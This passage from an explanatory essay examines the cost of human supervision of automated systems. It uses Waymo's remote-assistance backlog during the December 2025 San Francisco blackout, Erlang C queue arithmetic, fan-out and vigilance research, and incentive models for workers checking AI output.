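But profit per vehicle normally leaves out research and head-office costs, and Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. Its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $65.7 million. Divided among its 2,000 robotaxis, that is about $360 per car per day, more than six times what a car brought in on that best day in Shenzhen. Part of the loss comes from its trucks and other businesses, and a larger fleet would spread the cost of the software over more cars. But even with the 3,500 robotaxis Pony.ai planned to have by the end of 2026, the same loss would come to about $200 per car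 per day. The company needs many more cars, or much lower development costs, before its savings on drivers cover the cost of its engineers.

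## The San Francisco blackout, when robotaxis asked for help together

The staffing levels in the previous section suit ordinary days, when cars mostly need help independently of one another. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark lights that afternoon and evening, and so many requested remote assistance that some waited at junctions for an answer.

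### The afternoon and evening of December 20

At a January conference before the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) provided a timeline and a count in a written filing.

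Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the reply.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | First dark traffic lights detected; no notable trouble for several hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
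| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, remembers trouble starting sooner, and The Voice of San Francisco quotes her as saying that problems with the cars began "almost immediately" as the city went dark. She did not give a time, and the lights did not all fail at once, so the two accounts may describe different moments.

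Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as periods of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both reported those 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once, and the average was just under two stops per car.

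Waymo also points out that gridlock and erratic driving by others, rather than dark traffic lights, caused some of the stops. The count could also include cars waiting behind another stationary vehicle. This makes the total an upper limit on how often a car stood for two minutes or more because no agent had replied. The total excludes shorter stops, which can also block a junction.

The count doesn't show how long the cars stood there. If every stop had lasted exactly two minutes, the total would be 53 hours, so the real figure is higher. Waymo would not tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark light, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each stop.

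### The costs to the city

A taxi driver handles a dark traffic light alone, and the taxi company pays for the driver's time. But when Waymo's agents fell behind, people outside the company did some of the agents' work.

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the blackout on March 2, 2026. SFCTA's summary lists at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand, including at least two that first responders moved. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that another fire crew was temporarily short a firefighter, who had to deal with a Waymo that had entered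 an area the crew had closed off.

Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie tried to reach the company's executives himself and got through almost immediately.

At an assumed $60 an hour, those 53 minutes cost the city only $53 in wages. The effect on emergencies matters more, because a dispatcher on hold is not answering emergency calls, and a car in front of an ambulance delays a patient. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are "effectively subsidizing" driverless vehicles.

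The hotline should have been easy to staff. If each of the 31 calls had taken ten minutes, one person could have answered them all in a little over five hours, provided they arrived one at a time. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Assigning a few people only to the hotline would have cost little and kept the surge from delaying the most important calls.

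### Why a smaller team can look free

A few remote agents can serve many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. Call centres pool staff in the same way, and use the Erlang C model to decide how many people they need.

Suppose c agents share one queue, requests arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) a minute, and each takes s minutes to handle. The load, a = λ × s, is the number of agents who are busy on average. The chance that a new request has to wait is

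P = X / (X + Y)

where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!. The average wait, counting an immediate answer as zero, is

W = P × s / (c − a)

The term c − a is the number of agents to spare. As it approaches zero, the wait rises steeply.

In an invented case, a robotaxi company receives 10 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds, so the load is five agents.

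| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 1.7 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 4.9 seconds |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 18 seconds |

A manager who sees that the ten agents are idle half the time could cut the team to six. At $30 an hour, this would save $120 an hour, or about $1.05 million a year with round-the-clock cover. The average wait would rise by less than 18 seconds, which few passengers would notice, so the cut would appear harmless for months.

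Then a blackout triples the requests to 30 a minute for 20 minutes. That is enough work to keep 15 agents constantly busy, more than either team has, so Erlang C no longer gives an average wait. The queue grows until the surge ends, and we can calculate its length with simple arithmetic.

| | Ten agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered per minute | 20 | 12 |
| Backlog after 20 minutes | 200 | 360 |
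| Wait for a car that joins the queue at that point | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog after the surge | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Total time that cars spend waiting | 67 hours | 600 hours |

The smaller team has 60% of the larger one's capacity but takes nine times as long to recover. Once requests fall back to ten a minute, ten agents can handle the new requests and clear ten from the backlog each minute, while six agents can clear only two.

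If a surge like this came once a year, the smaller team would save $1.05 million and add 533 hours of waiting during the surge and its aftermath. That saves nearly $2,000 for each extra hour, far more than a stationary taxi loses in fares. Leaving aside the short waits on ordinary days, a company that counted only its own losses would choose the smaller team. A city might value those hours very differently, because its ambulances use the same streets.

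Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), that any agent can take the next request, and that no car leaves the queue before getting help. The surge arithmetic assumes steady rates, no backlog at the start and an immediate return to normal afterwards.

It also needs a fleet large enough to produce the backlog. If each waiting car sends only one request, 360 waiting requests mean 360 stationary cars, and enough others must still be moving to send 30 new requests a minute. A fleet of 100 cars could never have more than 100 requests waiting. The calculation may also underestimate the backlog, because stationary cars block others, which may then need help too.

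A blackout breaks the assumption that cars need help independently of one another. A double-parked van usually holds up one car at a time, so the requests it causes are spread over the day, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects every car it reaches. The same happens outside transport, as when a bank changes its fees and thousands of customers call in one morning. If a firm bases its staffing on records from a quiet year, those records won't include such a day.

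A company can reach the position of the six agents without dismissing anyone, by adding cars. In a blackout, a fleet ten times as large sends roughly ten times as many requests. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its present scale.

### Whether Waymo had too few agents

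At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood found it hard to believe that neither the number nor the location of Waymo's agents had mattered, since some of them work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, and that the company could add agents to meet demand.

Jain is probably right about location. Staff on the other side of the Pacific still had electricity, so they may be a better reserve for a local disaster than a team in San Francisco. Staff numbers are harder to judge. The 7,000 crossings over 11 hours average about 11 a minute. If each had prompted one 30-second request, between five and six agents would have been busy on average, out of the roughly 70 that Waymo later said it had on duty. A peak five times as high would have needed about 27.

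The requests must therefore have been more tightly bunched than this, more numerous, or much slower to answer. Slower answers are plausible, because an agent looking at a dark, gridlocked junction may have to wait for a gap in traffic, as a driver would. At three minutes each, the same requests would have occupied 32 agents on average, and a peak a little over twice that average would have needed all 70, who were also serving other cities. In the invented case, if each request during the surge took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the ten agents' backlog would reach 400 requests instead of 200.

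Smith offers another possibility, that companies manage their queues badly. He has seen across the industry that systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests are inadequate once requests exceed capacity, and he thinks this can make delays spiral. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to go while another stopped Waymo is blocking it. Smith was speculating, and he wrote most of his post before Waymo had explained the backlog.

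Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing assistance at once. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took, so outsiders can't tell whether it had too few agents or managed the queue badly.

### Four ways to shorten the queue

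The invented case gives a sense of how much each remedy could achieve. The table starts from the team of six.

| Change | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 3 hours |
| Cars send a third as many requests during the surge | None beyond the usual short queue | – |
| Ten reserve agents join after ten minutes | 180 | 7 minutes |
| The company suspends service after five minutes and requests return to normal | 90 | 45 minutes |

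Waymo relied most on the first of these remedies. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and Jain said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. Waymo pays for the engineering once and then needs fewer people during each blackout.

This remedy removes another human check, so it may make the cars less safe, though the evidence from December is encouraging. Waymo told the hearing that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. By the statistical rule that Lijo applied to AI drafts, that record would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crossing in 2,300 goes wrong. But agents had confirmed some of those crossings, so the figure does not describe cars acting alone. Waymo also does not disclose how often an agent's answer changes what a car does. Dropping the check was probably sensible,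 because human drivers cross dark junctions without asking anyone, and an agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in Austin. It will not help when many cars meet a problem other than dark traffic lights at the same time.

Waymo has also set up internal alerts that respond to a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. These have few drawbacks apart from the occasional false alarm. On December 20, such an alert would probably not have sounded until about 5 p.m., when the requests surged. The first lights had failed five hours earlier, so monitoring the power supply would have given far more warning. Waymo's decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic.

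Reserve staff would help whether or not the company foresaw the cause, but it has to train them and pay them to be available. Keeping four extra agents at their desks all year costs $1.05 million in the example. Employees with other jobs who can join the queue within ten minutes would cost much less, but they would need to practise. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, though Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, could not say how many people it had added. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Extra agents would not help if the blackout also took down the wireless network, a risk that Smith raises.

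Koopman thought that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Suspending at 5 p.m. instead of 5:55 would have cost only about $12,000 in fares, assuming $20 a ride and about 660 rides an hour, based on the fleet's 829 cars and average of about 19 rides per car per day. The risk of stranding passengers was a better argument for delay. Cooper said Waymo held off on pausing service and cancelling trips because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. The company could have refused new bookings while it finished the trips in progress. Even then, cars returning to a depot would have had to cross the same dark junctions, so requests for help would not have dropped at once.

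Rehearsals could show which of these measures work together. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, and Cummings said of the blackout, "This is not an edge case." Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, co-wrote a paper on robotaxi regulation recommending that regulators require companies to take part in emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive. A drill takes a few days of staff time, and a company can run one at its own test site.

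### Repeat incidents and new rules

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), and a remote agent cannot fix a flat battery.

Waymo acted earlier when storms arrived in November. On November 18, it reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). This was still too late to prevent every problem. One car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several causing traffic jams. The following Monday, Waymo stopped its San Francisco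 service at 4 a.m., before the next storms, and did not say when it would resume. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, quotes Mayor Lurie thanking the company for the decision.

Stopping in advance keeps cars out of the way of ambulances and shifts the cost back to the company in lost fares. Pausing 829 cars for a full day would lose about 15,800 rides at the same average of 19 per car, or $316,000 at $20 a ride. Taxis with drivers can keep working in heavy rain wherever the roads are open, so these lost fares are part of the cost of having no driver. Passengers also have to find another way home in a storm.

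Since July 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. KQED reports that officials must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, far less than the 53-minute wait. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) explains that the law also lets police cite manufacturers for traffic violations and allows emergency geofencing, which means ordering driverless cars to stay out of a marked area.

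A second law, Senate Bill 1246, takes effect in July 2028. The California Legislature considered an early version that required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, then loosened this to one for every five. On the previous section's assumptions, one worker for every five moving cars would cost $4.00 a ride, compared with $0.88 at Waymo's staffing level. A fixed ratio would also penalise a company whose software improved, because the company would need just as many workers even if its cars needed help less often. The ratio would have provided a large reserve for a day like December 20, but most of those workers would have been idle on other days.

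The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), contains no such ratio. It requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That capacity is useful only if there are agents to handle the sessions, and the summary doesn't specify how many agents companies must have. It does require companies to have enough staff to dispatch local technicians immediately after an incident or when emergency officials ask. In a fleetwide emergency, companies must also tell the affected cities where their cars are.

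That last duty could create another backlog. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that the bill then defined a fleetwide emergency so broadly that a problem involving only several cars might qualify. Dispatchers could receive so many notices about minor incidents that they would have less time for real emergencies.

Companies will face fines of up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The maximum for three cars would be $30,000, enough to pay for 1,000 hours of a technician's time at $30 an hour but less than 3% of the annual cost of four extra remote agents. A company that considered only the fine would therefore hire technicians to clear the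 road before it hired agents to prevent the blockage. The law also requires quarterly data on technicians' response times and fleetwide failures, and the state will publish summaries.

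## Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise

The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed remote assistance because so many cars needed help within a few hours. Even on a quiet day, one person can supervise only so many machines. Engineers have tried to measure that limit, mostly with simulated robots, drones and missiles. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied the opposite problem, which is that people with almost nothing to do stop noticing things.

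### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, derive it from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

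A machine that runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help takes up a tenth of somebody's attention. In general the share is interaction time divided by the sum of the two times, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's day:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For this machine, that gives 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

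Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out to 19. But improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run for longer if its operator gives it more elaborate instructions, which take longer to write. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This raises fan-out, but each robot gets less done.

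Interaction time also grows as a person supervises more machines, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Output therefore levels off, and beyond some point adding another machine doesn't increase it.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person can run and how long each stays active, then calculate the effort per robot. If someone can manage only 5.5 of the machines in the example, the formula implies that each one takes 2 minutes of their time per cycle instead of 1.

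### Drones, missiles and the 70% threshold

Missy Cummings, who called for backup remote operations after the blackout, was working on this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two decades earlier. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

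A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the two kinds of waiting together add one minute per cycle, fan-out in the example drops from 10 to 9 / 2 + 1 = 5.5.

To measure how long machines wait in practice, researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most participants were officers or trainee officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, though none had operated drones. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The simplest version showed a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

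On average, operators took 82 seconds to deal with a drone once they turned to it. A drone queued behind another waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem had gone unnoticed waited 264 seconds. Delays in noticing problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, even when the time operators spent solving problems is counted as waiting. In the busier session, including waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction was for the version that fired automatically.

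One version of the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to reschedule. This backfired when some operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Several long queues then built up near the end of the session.

Each version had only three participants, so these percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other jobs. The size of the unnoticed delays still matters because the call-centre model in the previous section counts only time spent in a queue. A robotaxi that sends its own requests for help should largely avoid unnoticed delays, except when its software fails to recognise that the car is doing the wrong thing and so never sends a request.

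In an earlier study, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Each operator had 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance seriously declines above 70% utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that found the same.

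That threshold is a rule of thumb from simulated missions and is unlikely to be exact for a control room or a claims department. An agent who answers easy questions may cope at 80%, while one who has to understand an unfamiliar junction each time may struggle at 60%. Researchers are also still revising the fan-out formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), including Goodrich, propose a version that they found more accurate than earlier ones.

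### What spare time does to the saving

The original formula assumes that the operator is busy every minute and that no two machines ever need help at the same time. The table shows what happens when a firm relaxes those assumptions. The firm has 1,000 of the machines in the example and pays its supervisors $30 an hour.

| Basis for staffing | Machines per person | People on duty | Wages per hour |
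|---|---|---|---|
| One person for each machine | 1 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| Supervisors busy all the time | 10 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Supervisors busy 70% of the time | 7 | 143 | $4,290 |
| One minute of waiting per cycle | 5.5 | 182 | $5,460 |

A firm that plans for full utilisation expects to cut its wage bill by 90%, but with realistic staffing the cut is between 82% and 86%. The plan overstates the saving only slightly if the firm used to employ one person for every machine.

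The error matters far more to a firm that already has a control room and wants to shrink it. Going from 143 people to 100 saves $1,290 an hour, entirely by using up the supervisors' spare time. That time lets them notice a machine that hasn't asked for help and handle surges like the one in San Francisco. The earlier estimate of utilisation at Cruise, 30% to 80%, covers both a comfortable workload and an overload.

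A planner shouldn't apply both corrections at once, because the lower fan-out of 5.5 machines already includes more slack than the 70% rule requires. With a minute of waiting per cycle, each machine needs one minute of help every 11 minutes, so 5.5 machines keep a supervisor busy only half of the time.

### Watching for rare events

As machines improve, their supervisors have less to do, and the danger shifts from overload to inattention. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step each second but occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

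Each half-hour included 12 double jumps, or one in every 150 movements. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, reported that people missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that, the miss rate rose only slightly. This tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer one watches is called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also found that people kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and that telling them how they were doing helped too. But a firm that rotates its watchers every half-hour needs twice as many, unless it has other useful work for them in between. A robotaxi agent who answers a steady stream of questions has a different job, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to how long that agent's shift should be.

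*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, argues that the decrement occurs because sustained watching uses up mental resources, and that people find it demanding. Psychologists had long blamed boredom. What an employer needs to spend money on depends on which explanation is right. Bored watchers can be given something else to do at the same desk, but that could make things worse for watchers who are worn out and need time off.

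Rare targets also cause errors among people who have only just started. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, as an airport screener looks for knives. Volunteers gave up sooner when they seldom found anything, and they missed more of the tools. They missed 7% when half of the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

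Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that some of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers take back their last answer, the effect almost disappeared. An undo button is cheap, so any firm with a repetitive checking job should provide one, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Wolfe and colleagues later found that the effect persisted with more realistic luggage, and Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found it among radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms slipped into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, compared with 12% when half of the mammograms in a session showed cancer.

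The person still checking a system can therefore become less reliable as the system makes fewer errors, but that doesn't mean more errors get through. The next table applies Wolfe's rates to a firm that checks 10,000 decisions, at the 31.25 cents per check from the first section's example.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the AI | 1,000 | 100 |
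| Share missed by the checker | 16% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 160 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 840 | 70 |
| Cost of each error caught | $3.72 | $44.64 |

The firm's customers are much better off with the better system, even though the checkers miss twice as large a share of the errors. But the checking is worse value, since each error caught now costs 12 times as much. Inattention explains only a small part of that increase. If checkers had still caught 84% of the errors, each one caught would have cost $37.20, because there were fewer to find. A firm that tested its checkers only under the old system would expect 16 errors to get through, but 30 actually would.

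Reliable software also gives people fewer chances to practise dealing with failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss of skill, which Bainbridge described in chemical plants. It calculates the smallest share of cases that someone must work through without relying on the AI in order to keep their skills:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from a failure, and γ is how fast skill fades. As π falls, h, the share of cases a person has to work through, rises towards 1. If φ is twice γ, that share is 83% when the AI fails one time in ten and 98% when it fails one time in 100. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the software's savings.

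This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* correctly notes that if checking a correct answer also teaches something, h still rises as the AI improves, unless such a check teaches exactly as much as a failure. But the effect can be tiny. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the figures in the example become 48% and 50%. How much a person learns from checking correct answers therefore matters more than the failure rate, but that amount can't be derived from the model.

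### What it costs to pay for attention

The experiments above measured what people can notice, but not whether employees have any reason to try. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that motivating people to check an AI system costs more as the system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this claim in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

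A simplified version of the model shows the mechanism. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful check always finds the mistake but costs a worker effort worth c. The firm can't see how carefully anyone looks, so it pays a reward R for every case that turns out to be right. A worker who checks ends up with R − c. One who approves everything gets R(1 − p) on average, since the AI is usually right. Checking is worth the effort only if

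R − c ≥ R(1 − p), which means R ≥ c / p

The firm gains p × L from each check, where L is the cost of an error. It should pay the reward only if p × L is at least c / p, so an error has to cost at least c / p². With c at 10 cents, the amounts grow quickly:

| AI errors | Reward needed per case | Error cost at which the reward is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
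| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |

If the firm could see effort directly, it would pay 10 cents a case. At one error in 1,000, the check would then be worthwhile for any error costing over $100. Almost all of the $100 reward goes to the worker for answers the AI would have got right anyway. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

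Yin and colleagues show that if a firm pays a fixed amount per correct answer, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the firm spot-checks only some of the answers. They prove that under more elaborate rules based on accuracy, pay must still rise without limit, though perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. At that rate, pay would only double as errors fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The theorem sets a minimum, so a rule that cheap may not exist.

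The model assumes that workers care only about money and effort, that they know how often the AI fails, and that the firm can't take money from them when they miss something. Real workers may misjudge the AI, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgements change their effort as the software improves. Many also take pride in their work or fear a lawsuit. The German radiologists described earlier still found a few cancers in scans that their software had tagged as normal, though the model predicts that they would hardly have looked. Effort is also sometimes visible, since a firm can record whether a reviewer opened the source documents and for how long, although a bored reviewer can leave a document open.

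The result also applies only to pay that depends on whether the final answer is right. A firm that keeps the AI's original answer could instead pay a bounty for each genuine correction. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases, a $100 bounty costs an average of 10 cents a case, a thousandth of the cost of paying $100 for every correct answer. But a worker's income would depend on luck. Someone who carefully checked 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of earning no bounty.

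Planted errors make workers' income steadier. Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. Because workers can't tell which cases are tests, a $10 bonus gives them a reason to check every case even if only 1% contain planted errors. The expected cost is 10 cents a case however accurate the AI becomes. In simulations, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the model assumes.

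Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The practice also helps people spot rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, kept searchers alert when targets became rare again. A firm can also use planted errors to measure what share of errors its checkers catch. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the firm must remove any that the checkers miss before they reach a customer. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected, which are realistic but limited in supply.

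Knowledge at Wharton lists other ways a firm could respond to the paradox. It could delay adopting the AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The simplified model can justify the last option. If an error costs $5,000 and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, errors cost an average of $5 a case when nobody checks, but getting people to check requires a reward of $100. A system that is wrong one time in ten requires a reward of only $1, and the checkers catch every error. Planting errors also keeps people checking, and it costs less because it makes the AI less reliable for the checkers but not for the customers.

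A firm should stop paying for a check when even the cheapest way of keeping people attentive costs more than the errors they would catch. In the first section's worked example, that limit was $312.50 per error, counting only wages. Adding 10 cents a case to keep checkers attentive raises it to $412.50, plus the cost of the tests. The increase is small compared with the $100,000 in the table, so a firm that finds its checkers inattentive should try a better contract before it gives up on checking.

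Even attentive people sometimes fail to improve on an AI's decisions. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, and colleagues studied hundreds of radiologists and found that those with access to an AI tool did about as well, on average, as those without it, according to Wharton Human AI Research. Yet the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and overlooked that it was based on the same scan they were looking at. Moehring suggested fully automating decisions where the AI is confident and having people focus on harder ones. This avoids paying for checks that don't work, but risks missing cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

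### People who supervise AI agents

Supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can be tiring because there is too much to verify or too little to hold the supervisor's attention. The behavioural scientist Hallsworth notes in the commentary *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that one person may face both problems on the same day. The remedies conflict, because assigning fewer agents to relieve overload also leaves a bored supervisor with less to do.

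The most widely reported evidence on overload is a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues published the results in Harvard Business Review as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), and define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). ITPro reported that the rate was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, but around 9% among managers and other leaders.

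Oversight had the strongest link to strain. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* gives the sizes of the differences:

| Group | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Workers with high oversight demands | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Workers with "brain fry" | 33% more decision fatigue, 39% more major errors |
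| Workers with "brain fry", intention to quit | 34%, compared with 25% |
| Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks | 15% lower burnout scores |

All of these figures are self-reported, including the errors. The survey asked whether people had *ever* felt this kind of fatigue, so 14% is not the share who feel it on a normal working day. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI or an overfull schedule had tired them. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether the AI use came before the fatigue, and people in stressful jobs may have turned to more AI tools. BCG sells advice on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems that careful management can solve.

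Taken at face value, these figures suggest a moderate cost. If 14% of AI users are affected, and nine more in every 100 of those want to leave, then between one and two extra people per 100 AI users want to leave, and some of them will stay. If affected users make 39% more major errors and everyone otherwise makes the same number, total major errors rise by about 5%. Such costs would rarely cancel a large saving on wages. But Axios quotes Julie Bedard of BCG saying that the fatigue affected people whom others saw as high performers, and losing one would do the most harm to a firm that has cut its staff to a few expert reviewers.

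The survey also provides a rough figure for fan-out, as respondents felt most productive with three AI tools at once and less productive with more than four. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, a fan-out of three means that a tool runs for only twice as long as a person takes to deal with it. That ratio could improve as agents work alone for longer, but a longer task usually leaves more to check. An agent that works for four hours and then needs an hour of review allows a fan-out of five, and one that works for eight hours and needs two hours of review also allows five. Feeling productive is a poor measure of output, so the peak at three still needs to be tested with real work.

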